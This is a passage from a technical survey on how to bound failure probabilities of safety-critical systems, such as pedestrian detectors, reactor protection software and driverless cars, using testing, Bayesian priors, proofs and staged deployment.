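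The method was tested on the object detector YOLOv12 with the BDD100K driving dataset. The table shows how many of the labelled people the detector found.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

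The last column differs from the observed share because the method adds one detection and one miss to the counts for each situation. For fog, this gives (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25%. The addition hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it prevents an extreme estimate when there is only one observation. For example, the detector missed the only truck in fog at night, and the estimated share detected is one-third instead of zero.

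The 25% figure is very uncertain. With only 22 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, provided the cases are independent. An engineer could respond by collecting more data in fog or by excluding fog from the operational design domain. The pooled figure of 65.3% would not prompt either decision, because fewer than one in 1,000 of the people counted were in fog at dawn or dusk.

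The combined estimate from Herd and colleagues is also 65.3%, but with more uncertainty. It matches the pooled figure because the weights come from the same dataset as the tests. A profile from another source could change the estimate. For example, in a place where fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 10% of encounters with people, the share detected would fall to about 61%.

The system may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to fog, the method counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 of a failure in fog. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. Even a few wrong assignments had a visible effect because there was little real data.

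Splitting the results also allows a separate requirement for each group. Wiesbrock describes a system that may miss a person on a railway track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately, so each group needs enough tests of its own.

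Situations can be divided only so finely before there is too little data for each one. Herd and colleagues point out that in a realistic domain with dozens of attributes, many situations would have hardly any observations. Their overall estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody defined.

### When the profile changes

A profile can change after the tests are finished, for example when a manufacturer starts selling the car in a country with longer winters. Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs and updating the estimated profile, with a program that raises an alert if the mix changes suddenly. This needs no labels and would detect an increase in night driving, but it would not detect a change in the correct answers, such as a decision to count scooter riders as pedestrians. CUBICS also does not discount old results, so a detector that has recently become worse at night may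 keep a good record for some time.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much a change of profile can weaken a claim based on tests without failures. Their subject is the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which must shut the reactor down in several classes of emergency. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of use and the system has passed nᵢ tests in that class, the upper bound on the failure probability is approximately

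max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, which makes the last factor about 3. When the tests follow the profile, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every class and the bound is the usual 3 divided by the total number of tests. When they don't, the bound depends on the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. Passing every test is still consistent with some failures, and in the worst case they are all in that class.

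The example has 3,000 tests in five classes. The original profile matches the tests, but then class 3 becomes more common and class 5 less common.

| Class | Tests passed | Original share of use | New share of use | 3 × new share / tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.0008 |

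The bound rises from 0.001 to 0.051, although the system has not changed and has never failed a test. The exact calculation gives 0.040, which is 40 times the original bound. Six passes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 39% in class 3, and 39% of that class's 10.2% share is about 4%. By the approximate formula, the 3,000 tests now give the same bound as about 59 tests that follow the new profile.

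Preparing for such a change takes less work than repeating the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo show that 300 extra tests in class 3, a tenth of the original number, would have kept the bound at about 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep the bound at 0.001 for any change of up to ten percentage points in a class's share. If nothing is known about the profile, each class needs about 3,000 tests to support the same bound, or 15,000 for the five classes.

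The method assumes that the oracle detects every failure and that the conditions within each class stay the same. The first assumption is reasonable for a reactor, because the right response to each simulated emergency is to shut it down, but much less so for a pedestrian detector. A class with no tests has to count as failing every time, so if 1% of driving takes place in a kind of weather that nobody tested, the bound cannot be lower than 1%, however many tests the detector has passed in other conditions.

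## How many tests without failure are enough?

If a network passes every test, the estimate k/n of its failure probability is zero, whether it has passed ten tests or ten million. It is more useful to calculate the highest failure probability at which that many passes in a row would still be plausible.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence 1 − α that p is below a limit p₀, the tester needs enough tests that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all with a probability of at most α:

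(1 − p₀)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀). When p₀ is small, this is close to ln(1/α) / p₀. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, which gives the bound of 3/n in earlier sections. At 99%, it is about 4.6.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of this kind for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The limit was one failure in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence. Since ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 = 4,602.9, the software had to pass 4,603 tests in a row, and the utility planned 5,000. Everyone involved accepted that the reactor simulator produced realistic emergencies and that every verdict would be correct. For a limit of one failure in a billion demands at 95% confidence, the same formula gives about 3 billion tests.

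Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating a system that passes as if its failure probability really were 0.001 at worst. They assume that every value of p is equally likely before testing, and calculate that after n passes the probability of no failure in the next m demands is (n + 1) / (n + 1 + m). After 4,602 passes, this probability is 99% for the next 46 demands but only 50% for the next 4,603.

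### When a test fails

One failure need not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests required. The tester now needs enough tests that a system at the limit would fail at most once with a probability of at most α:

(1 − p₀)^n + np₀(1 − p₀)^(n−1) ≤ α

For the reactor, this gives 6,636 tests in total. With two failures the total is 8,403, and with three it is 10,042.

The tester has to decide before starting what will happen after a failure. A system exactly at the limit has a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. If its developer can try again after each failed attempt without repairing anything, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

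Extending a test after a failure also weakens the result. Suppose a tester plans 4,603 tests but continues to 6,636 if exactly one of them fails. Each total is correct on its own, but a system at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing is 1.6% instead of 1%. Each further extension would raise that chance.

In safety-critical work, engineers must also repair any fault that a test reveals. The reactor's assessors considered treating the repaired software as new and repeating the original test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the earlier failure, and an early failure suggests that the software is poor. Under their first alternative, the later the failure, the shorter the next test. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must pass another 5,635, but if it fails on the last demand of the original test, the repaired version must pass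 only 2,033 more.

They prefer a rule based on future performance, such as a 99% probability of surviving the next 46 demands. This rule also requires 4,602 passes at first, but the total rises to 9,229 after one failure. No matter when the failure occurs, the next series of tests is longer than the first. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the software worse.

### The exact bound and Hoeffding's inequality

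The calculations above use the exact binomial distribution of passes and failures. *Hoeffding's inequality* is more general and applies to the average of any n independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that the observed average is below the true one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). If no test fails, using this bound to show that p is below p₀ takes ln(1/α) / (2p₀²) tests.

| Limit on failure probability | Exact bound, 95% | Exact bound, 99% | Hoeffding, 99% |
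|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 230 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^18 |

Making the limit on the failure probability ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests with the exact bound, but 100 times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality is less efficient here because it allows for results that vary widely, and the results of a system that almost never fails hardly vary.

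Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using Hoeffding's inequality to certify neural networks. A regulator would set a limit on the failure probability, and the developer would test whether the network meets it. Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10^−9 at 99% confidence. They write that the developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. It is 2.3 × 10^18 tests, which would take about 7 billion years at ten images a second, compared with 15 years for the exact bound.

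Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. They need it because their method gives each image a score instead of a pass or fail. The score is the estimated chance that a slight alteration to the image changes the network's answer, which a program calculates from many altered copies. The inequality bounds the average of these chances. A tester could instead alter each image once, at random, and record a pass or a fail. The average failure probability would be the same, and the exact bound would apply.

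A more serious problem is that the method starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. If a detector misses the woman by the hedge in the original photograph, the calculation excludes that photograph. A detector could therefore qualify for a certificate of 10^−9 and still miss many people.

The units also differ, because the limit is per hour of operation and the scores are per altered image. At ten images a second, a limit of 10^−9 per hour corresponds to about 2.8 × 10^−14 per image.

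The estimates are also too rough for such a limit. In one check on a language model, they differed from the exact values by up to 0.17 percentage points, which is 1.7 million times as large as 10^−9. The braking example describes the procedure but gives no test results.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) takes a more sensible approach to testing control software that learns by trial and error. It uses the exact bound for the software's failure probability and Hoeffding's inequality only for average rewards and costs.

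### The limits on ultra-high reliability

The figure of 10^−9 comes from civil aviation, which requires some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

The central argument of *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is that nobody can demonstrate this level of reliability by testing before use. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and a system runs for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

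Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from a required failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

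They also considered fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability was still 98% per input after one fault was removed, and removing five more cut it to 0.08%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults in all to meet the aviation requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the faults left by then would rarely cause a failure.

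Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that seldom receive an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. The exception applies to reactor protection software because emergencies are rare, but not to software that processes a constant stream of images from a car's camera.

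These arguments concern the limits of testing, and a system may be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. Other evidence can support a stronger claim, as the next section explains, but Littlewood and Strigini expected even that claim to fall well short of 10^−9.

Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their message still held, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They pointed out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. A neural network detector running at 10,000 images a second would process 4.6 billion in just over five days, but nobody could check the labels on all of them.

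They also point out that their first paper set no fixed limit, although other authors often cite it for one of 10^−4 or 10^−5. What testing can support depends on the system, the evidence and how much someone is willing to pay.

### What driverless miles show

The best-known calculation for cars is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites it, among other works, for the conclusion that proving safety by driving would take millions or billions of miles.

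Road traffic in the United States kills roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably have a death over that distance. By Wiesbrock's formula for comparing two failure rates, such a fleet would need about 3.2 billion miles for a 95% chance of showing that its rate was below the human one.

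Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
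|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on these roads. Waymo adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to account for crashes not reported to the police, but does not do this for serious injuries, so that comparison may understate Waymo's advantage. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

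The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries and contains only about three crashes. The 95% upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and about 2.9 if all of them were. Neither bound is below the rough American average of one death per 100 million miles. The 95% fall in the combined category makes a fall in deaths likely, because many of the crashes that cause serious injuries can also cause deaths, but there are too few crashes to show it directly.

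Zero crashes is stronger evidence of safety when a fleet has driven farther, as Waymo's results for single cities show. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than them would almost certainly have had at least one. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9, and such a fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

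All of this evidence comes from places where the cars already drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The miles also come from public use, so they do not contradict the argument that testing *before* use cannot establish very high reliability. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 14 million hours. Even with no failures, that would support only an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2 × 10^−7 per hour, more than 200 times the aviation limit.

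### Testing chosen scenarios instead

Because ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, car makers prefer *scenario-based testing*, in which they choose dangerous situations and run them in a simulator or on a test track. Zhao and colleagues argue that this practice does not answer some basic questions, including when to stop testing and how much risk remains. A tester who has covered every scenario on a list still does not know how often the car will fail in use.

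They also show that choosing scenarios is not always the better way to find faults. In the simplest case, a car has one fault, which occurs in only one class of scenario. Suppose there are 100 classes and the budget allows 10,000 tests, either 100 per class or all drawn at random from the operational profile. In both rows below, the fault causes a failure in one of every 10,000 scenarios the car meets in use.

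| Where the fault lies | Chance that random tests miss it | Chance that 100 tests per class miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A class that makes up 0.1% of use, where 10% of cases fail | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| A class that makes up 10% of use, where 0.1% of cases fail | 37% | 90% |

Equal testing works well when the faulty class is rare in use and badly when it is common, but a tester seldom knows in advance which applies. The number of faults found is also a poor guide to safety. A study of large IBM systems found that many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so removing dozens of them might make less difference than removing one that often causes failures.

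Scenario tests can still provide a failure probability if the tester reweights the results by the operational profile, as with a balanced test set.

A simulator adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether it gives nearly the same failure rate as real driving. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these results give only 83%. An improved simulator with 58 near misses meets the requirement.

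Comparing a simulator's results with road tests works for near misses because they are common. If the failure of interest occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, 500 road tests will probably contain none. A simulator that can never reproduce the failure will also show none, so the two will seem to agree perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and how its makers developed it.

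### Dependent tests and new software

The zero-failure bound applies to independent tests. Littlewood and Wright consider independence reasonable for a reactor because emergencies are far apart in time, and GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a new random state before every run. Independence is less safe to assume for images from a car's camera.

Suppose a detector passes 30,000 frames, taken from 300 encounters with pedestrians at 100 frames each. If the frames were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 10,000. But if the detector either finds a person in every frame of an encounter or misses them in every frame, there are only 300 independent tests and the bound is 1 in 100. The truth is probably in between, so a cautious tester would count encounters.

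After a software update, it is unclear which earlier test results still count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Retraining a neural network makes the problem particularly difficult because it can change the output for any input, including inputs unrelated to the failure that prompted the retraining. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update.

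The new tests also need new inputs. If engineers retrain a detector on the images it failed and rerun the same test, a perfect score may only show that it has learned those images.

Waymo's total likewise combines miles driven over several years, and Zhao and colleagues note that updates can break the usual assumption that the failure rate is constant. Counting all the miles is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the one before, but the total cannot establish that. According to Quartz, the fleet passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. If a major update at the start of that period had required restarting the count, three months without a death would support an upper bound no tighter than six fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

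## Can other evidence replace some of the tests?

The bound from tests alone doesn't include anything the assessor knew beforehand. The engineers may have run the system for years in a simulator, compared it with earlier products, or proved that part of it obeys a rule. Counting such evidence can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but someone then has to justify how much weight to give it.

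### Starting from a partial belief

Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the *posterior*, a new distribution that gives more weight than the prior to values that make the test results more likely.

Choosing the prior is difficult because an assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below one in 10,000", but can hardly defend a complete curve covering every value from 0 to 1. Many people pick a convenient curve, such as one that treats all values as equally likely. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that doing so adds assumptions the assessor cannot justify, and that these assumptions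 can determine the result when the tests produce few or no failures.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial prior belief. It uses the worst posterior that any prior consistent with that belief would give. The method comes from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

Suppose an assessor has confidence a that a network's accuracy is at least b₁, and wants to claim that its failure probability is at most b. The network then passes n independent tests without a failure. If it meets the accuracy target, the worst case is that it only just does so, because it then has the lowest chance of passing every test, b₁^n. If it does not, the worst case is a failure probability only just above b, because such a network has the best chance of passing anyway, (1 − b)^n. Bayes' theorem gives

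confidence = a·b₁^n / (a·b₁^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n)

Salako and Muhammad apply this to the kind of monitor whose log appeared earlier, which allows or blocks a car's manoeuvres. Their assessor is 90% confident that its accuracy is at least 1 − 1.09 × 10^−10. To claim a failure probability of at most one in a billion with 95% confidence, the assessor needs

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (10^−9 − 1.09 × 10^−10) ≈ 8.4 × 10^8

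tests without failure. Without any prior belief, the number is about 3 × 10^9. The saving depends heavily on a.

| Prior confidence that the monitor meets its target | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 billion |
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 840 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 95% confident before testing starts needs 840 million fewer tests than one who is 90% confident, even if the two differ only in opinion. An assessor with little initial confidence needs more tests than the usual bound requires.

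The two kinds of 95% confidence also mean different things. With tests alone, it means that a network whose failure rate is at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. Only the Bayesian figure is the probability that this network's failure rate is below the limit, and it holds only for someone who accepts the prior belief.

No number of tests can support a bound below the assessor's target, because the stated belief gives no reason to think the monitor is better than that. For a bound of 1.2 × 10^−10, just above the target, the formula requires 68 billion tests, compared with 25 billion for the usual method.

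Zhao, Salako and colleagues do the same calculation for deaths per mile. The usual method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the worst prior for predicting future failures differs from the worst prior for a confidence bound. An assessor therefore has to find the worst prior again for each new claim, because the one used for an earlier claim may be too favourable.

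### What a single failure does

One death would raise the requirement in the car example from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by the same theorem. The assessor in that example also assumes that no car can have a death rate below 10^−15 per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the worst case is that a good car's death rate would be close to that minimum. Such a car would be very unlikely to have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence that the tested car is not a good one.

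The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a needed intervention, and the effect of a failure also depends on whether the log records which type it was. Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, which differ in whether the assessor knows the type of each failure and in how low the failure probabilities could be. As long as no failures occur, all four theorems give the same required number of tests. The next table applies them to the claim of one in a billion when the monitor fails once after 840 million passes.

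| What the log shows | What the assessor assumes | Further passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure of unknown type | The total failure probability is at least 10^−15 | 13.7 billion |
| One failure of known type | Each type has a probability of at least 10^−15 | 15.5 billion |
| One failure of known type | The total failure probability is at least 10^−15 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a real danger. If the observed failure was a missed danger, such a monitor could not have produced it. The worst-case confidence therefore falls to zero, and later successes cannot raise it.

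In the first row, the log records only that a failure occurred. A good monitor could also have caused it, so further passes can restore confidence. A company that records less about its failures may therefore need less evidence to recover from them. The assessor has still used the worst prior, but the resulting guarantee covers only the evidence included in the calculation. The gap widens for stricter claims. After about 9 × 10^11 passes, one failure can require 1,000 times as many further passes if its type is known, even when the assessor assumes that both types are possible.

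When logs are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. With two failures of unknown type, the assessor would consider two needless interventions, two missed ones, and one of each.

A permanent loss of confidence after one failure is hard to take literally, since few engineers would believe that a monitor could never make one kind of mistake. Assuming a minimum probability for each kind of mistake avoids this result. The minimum is easy to defend for a pedestrian detector, because such detectors both miss people and report people who are not there. But those errors also make it hard to believe that a detector fails less than once in nine billion images.

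The calculation also leaves out errors in the ground truth. If the oracle catches only half of the failures, the assessor needs about 1.7 billion tests instead of 840 million. An oracle that wrongly fails one correct output in a billion has a 57% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 840 million tests, and the assessor would then have to use the second table instead of the first.

If tests may be dependent, passing more of them can even lower confidence. In an example by Salako and Muhammad with a bound of 1%, the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Passes raise the worst-case confidence at first, but a long enough run of them lowers it towards zero, since the run may show only that driving conditions stayed easy.

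### Proving part of the input space safe

A proof can replace some of the tests. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, divide a program's inputs into regions and try to prove that it behaves correctly throughout each one. If the proofs cover everything except a region that makes up a share w of use, the failure probability is w times the failure rate inside that region. Showing that this probability is below a limit τ then takes about 3w/τ tests from that region without failure.

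For a failure rate limit of one in a billion, testing alone takes 3 billion runs. If proof covers all but 0.1% of use, 3 million runs are enough, all within the unproved region. If the unproved share is below one in a billion, no tests are necessary.

One example is a small safety monitor that takes a single number as input. A solver proves that the program is safe for all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. The tester then samples only from inputs of 50 or above, the other 0.57%, where each test is about 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

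Ray and Thakkar evaluated the method on ordinary programs that work with whole numbers. Of 126 programs from a verification competition, it determined the exact failure rate for 59, compared with 51 for a method that relies on proof alone. The programs came without an operational profile, so the researchers supplied one in which small inputs were more common.

Replacing tests of a neural network with a proof requires a specification that a prover can check. The ACAS Xu networks have one, but a network that satisfies it can still advise a turn too late to prevent a near-collision. If the claim is about near-collisions, a proof that the network advises a turn does not justify leaving the encounters it covers out of the tests.

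For a pedestrian detector, proofs cover only images that differ slightly from a labelled one, and these are a very small share of the images a camera will capture. If such images made up 10% of use, w would be 0.9 and the proofs would replace only a tenth of the tests, even if every label were right.

The calculation also requires knowing the profile exactly, both to find w and to draw tests from the remaining region in the right proportions. If the unproved inputs make up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, the same 3 million tests support a limit of only one in 100 million. Ray and Thakkar leave uncertainty about the profile to future work.

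Proofs can also be wrong. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) point out in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that even a correct proof concerns an abstract object, such as program code that meets a formal specification, and does not establish that a real computer will do what its users need. Tests confined to the unproved region cannot expose failures in the proved region, so it is sensible to run some tests there as well.

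### Widening use in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem for developers of driverless cars. Only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about the cars' safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. In practice, companies start small and expand. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its service to the public in 10 American cities, as Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

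Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can go. They ask how likely a system is to get through a given amount of future use without a mishap, such as an accident. Their assessor states one belief, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If a faulty system fails with probability q on each trip, the chance of surviving the next F trips after S safe ones is

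(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(S+F)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^S)

The calculation uses the value of q that makes this chance smallest. A system with a high q would probably have failed already, and one with a very low q will probably survive the next F trips too, so the worst value lies in between. The result depends only on the prior probability P and the ratio of future to past use. The table shows the P that the assessor needs.

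| Future use as a multiple of past use | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7.1% | 53% |

An assessor needs little prior confidence to support a short extension. After 100 days of safe use, an assessor who initially gave the system only a 7% chance of being free of faults can still be 95% confident that the next four days will be safe. To be equally confident about the next 500 days, the assessor must initially give it a 92% chance. That assessor already believes there is at least a 92% chance that no mishap will ever occur, so the 100 safe days add only three percentage points to that confidence.

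A growing fleet uses up the permitted amount of driving faster. In one example, five vehicles run safely for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With a prior of 92%, this supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the maker adds ten vehicles a month, that allowance lasts about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the allowance lasts more than 15 months. Decision-makers can therefore choose how fast to expand based on the risk they accept.

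Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini do not expect assessors to be very confident that a car for public roads is free of dangerous faults. For early trials, they suggest relying instead on a belief that the accident rate is below some bound. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the rate is at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. If that belief is right, a test fleet that drives a million kilometres has at most a 1% chance of an accident, which is close enough to zero to use the table. To give 90% confidence that a stage will be free of accidents, the stage can be three times as long as all the safe driving before it. The approximation is no longer accurate once the fleet has driven much further, which happens well before mass production.

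Expanding a fleet often changes the roads or the software as well as the number of cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence carries over when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death moves to a new city or gets new software. If the assessor is certain that the change makes the car no less safe, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

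The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the original car needed. The assessor was 90% confident that the original car met its target, but is only 80% confident that the changed car is no worse than the original. An extremely long record for the old version can even count against the new one, because a small doubt about whether the new version is equally good matters more when the old one seems almost perfect.

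Staged deployment limits the number of people exposed to an unsafe system, but it does not make the first stage safe. The first passengers and pedestrians face the risk when there is the least evidence from use, and those who encounter the system just after a major update are in a similar position. The decision to begin deployment must therefore depend on other evidence.

### Where the first belief comes from

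For ordinary software, that evidence may support a belief that the program has no dangerous faults. Bertolino and Strigini show why such a belief is attractive for products in wide use. A million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years make 3 billion trips. Even if the probability of failure is only one in a billion per trip, the chance of no failures in all those trips is just 5%. If there is a 90% chance that the software has no faults, the chance of no failures is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make.

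They consider such a belief plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly, or for one kind of failure that a proof rules out. The belief still needs support from statistics, such as how many similar programs turned out to have no faults, and they found that nobody was collecting the statistics needed.

Driverless cars may contain a simple program of this kind, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Zhao, Salako and colleagues rely on such monitors to justify their 90% belief. But Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini caution that dangerous situations can be subtle and that nobody can judge a monitor separately from the car it protects. In SMIRK, a simple rule could prevent braking when the radar detects nothing ahead, but it could not determine whether a detected object is a person.

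Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose deriving the prior from the way engineers build and check the network itself. They divide its failure probability into three parts:

- The *Bayes error* is the rate that even the best possible classifier could not avoid, for example because people disagree about the right label.
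- The *approximation error* is the additional error of the best network with the chosen architecture.
- The *estimation error* is the further shortfall of the network that training actually produced.

Better data collection, design and training each address one of these parts. In principle, good work at every stage could support some confidence that the second and third parts are zero. Zhao, Banks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to quantify most of these activities.

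The worked example uses robustness proofs instead. Inputs lie along a line, all equally likely, and a prover shows that the network's answer stays constant within a certain distance of each labelled input. If these intervals cover 99.9% of the line, the failure probability is at most 0.1%, provided the prover has no bugs, the network is right at each labelled input, and every input in an interval has the same correct label as the labelled input. The assessor's confidence that these conditions hold becomes the prior confidence, a. Photographs have hundreds of thousands of dimensions instead of one, so the regions around a set of labelled images would cover almost none of the input space.

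The Bayes error sets another limit. Suppose one image in 1,000 is so unclear that only nine of 11 people see a pedestrian in it. Even the best classifier will disagree with a randomly chosen labeller on 2/11 of those images, or about 1.8 in 10,000 of all images. A network with no reducible error could therefore still fail far more often than once in a billion when judged by such labels.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shares two authors with the 2020 framework but is more sceptical. It argues that a perfect network for a real task is unlikely to exist, because failures are too easy to find.

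The assessor could instead ask experts. Salako and Muhammad point to formal procedures, used in nuclear risk studies, that turn expert judgement into probabilities. These procedures let others inspect the reasoning but do not guarantee that it is correct. For a target of 1.09 × 10^−10, the experts have no track record to learn from, because confirming by testing that even one earlier system met it would take about 27 billion tests without failure. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment before use can be.

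A modest target is easier to defend. If an assessor has good grounds for 90% confidence that a network fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, about 750 tests without failure are enough to claim a failure rate of at most 0.2%. Without that prior confidence, the claim would take 1,500 tests. The prior evidence therefore halves the labelling, although labelling 1,500 images would have been affordable anyway.

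## What do small benchmark experiments show?

Most of the evidence for neural-network oracles and test methods comes from small experiments. Researchers take a few networks that perform the same task and either a simulator or a public dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR-10. They run the new method on the test images and compare its results with the recorded labels. They often also create artificial failures by blurring images or altering them to fool the network.

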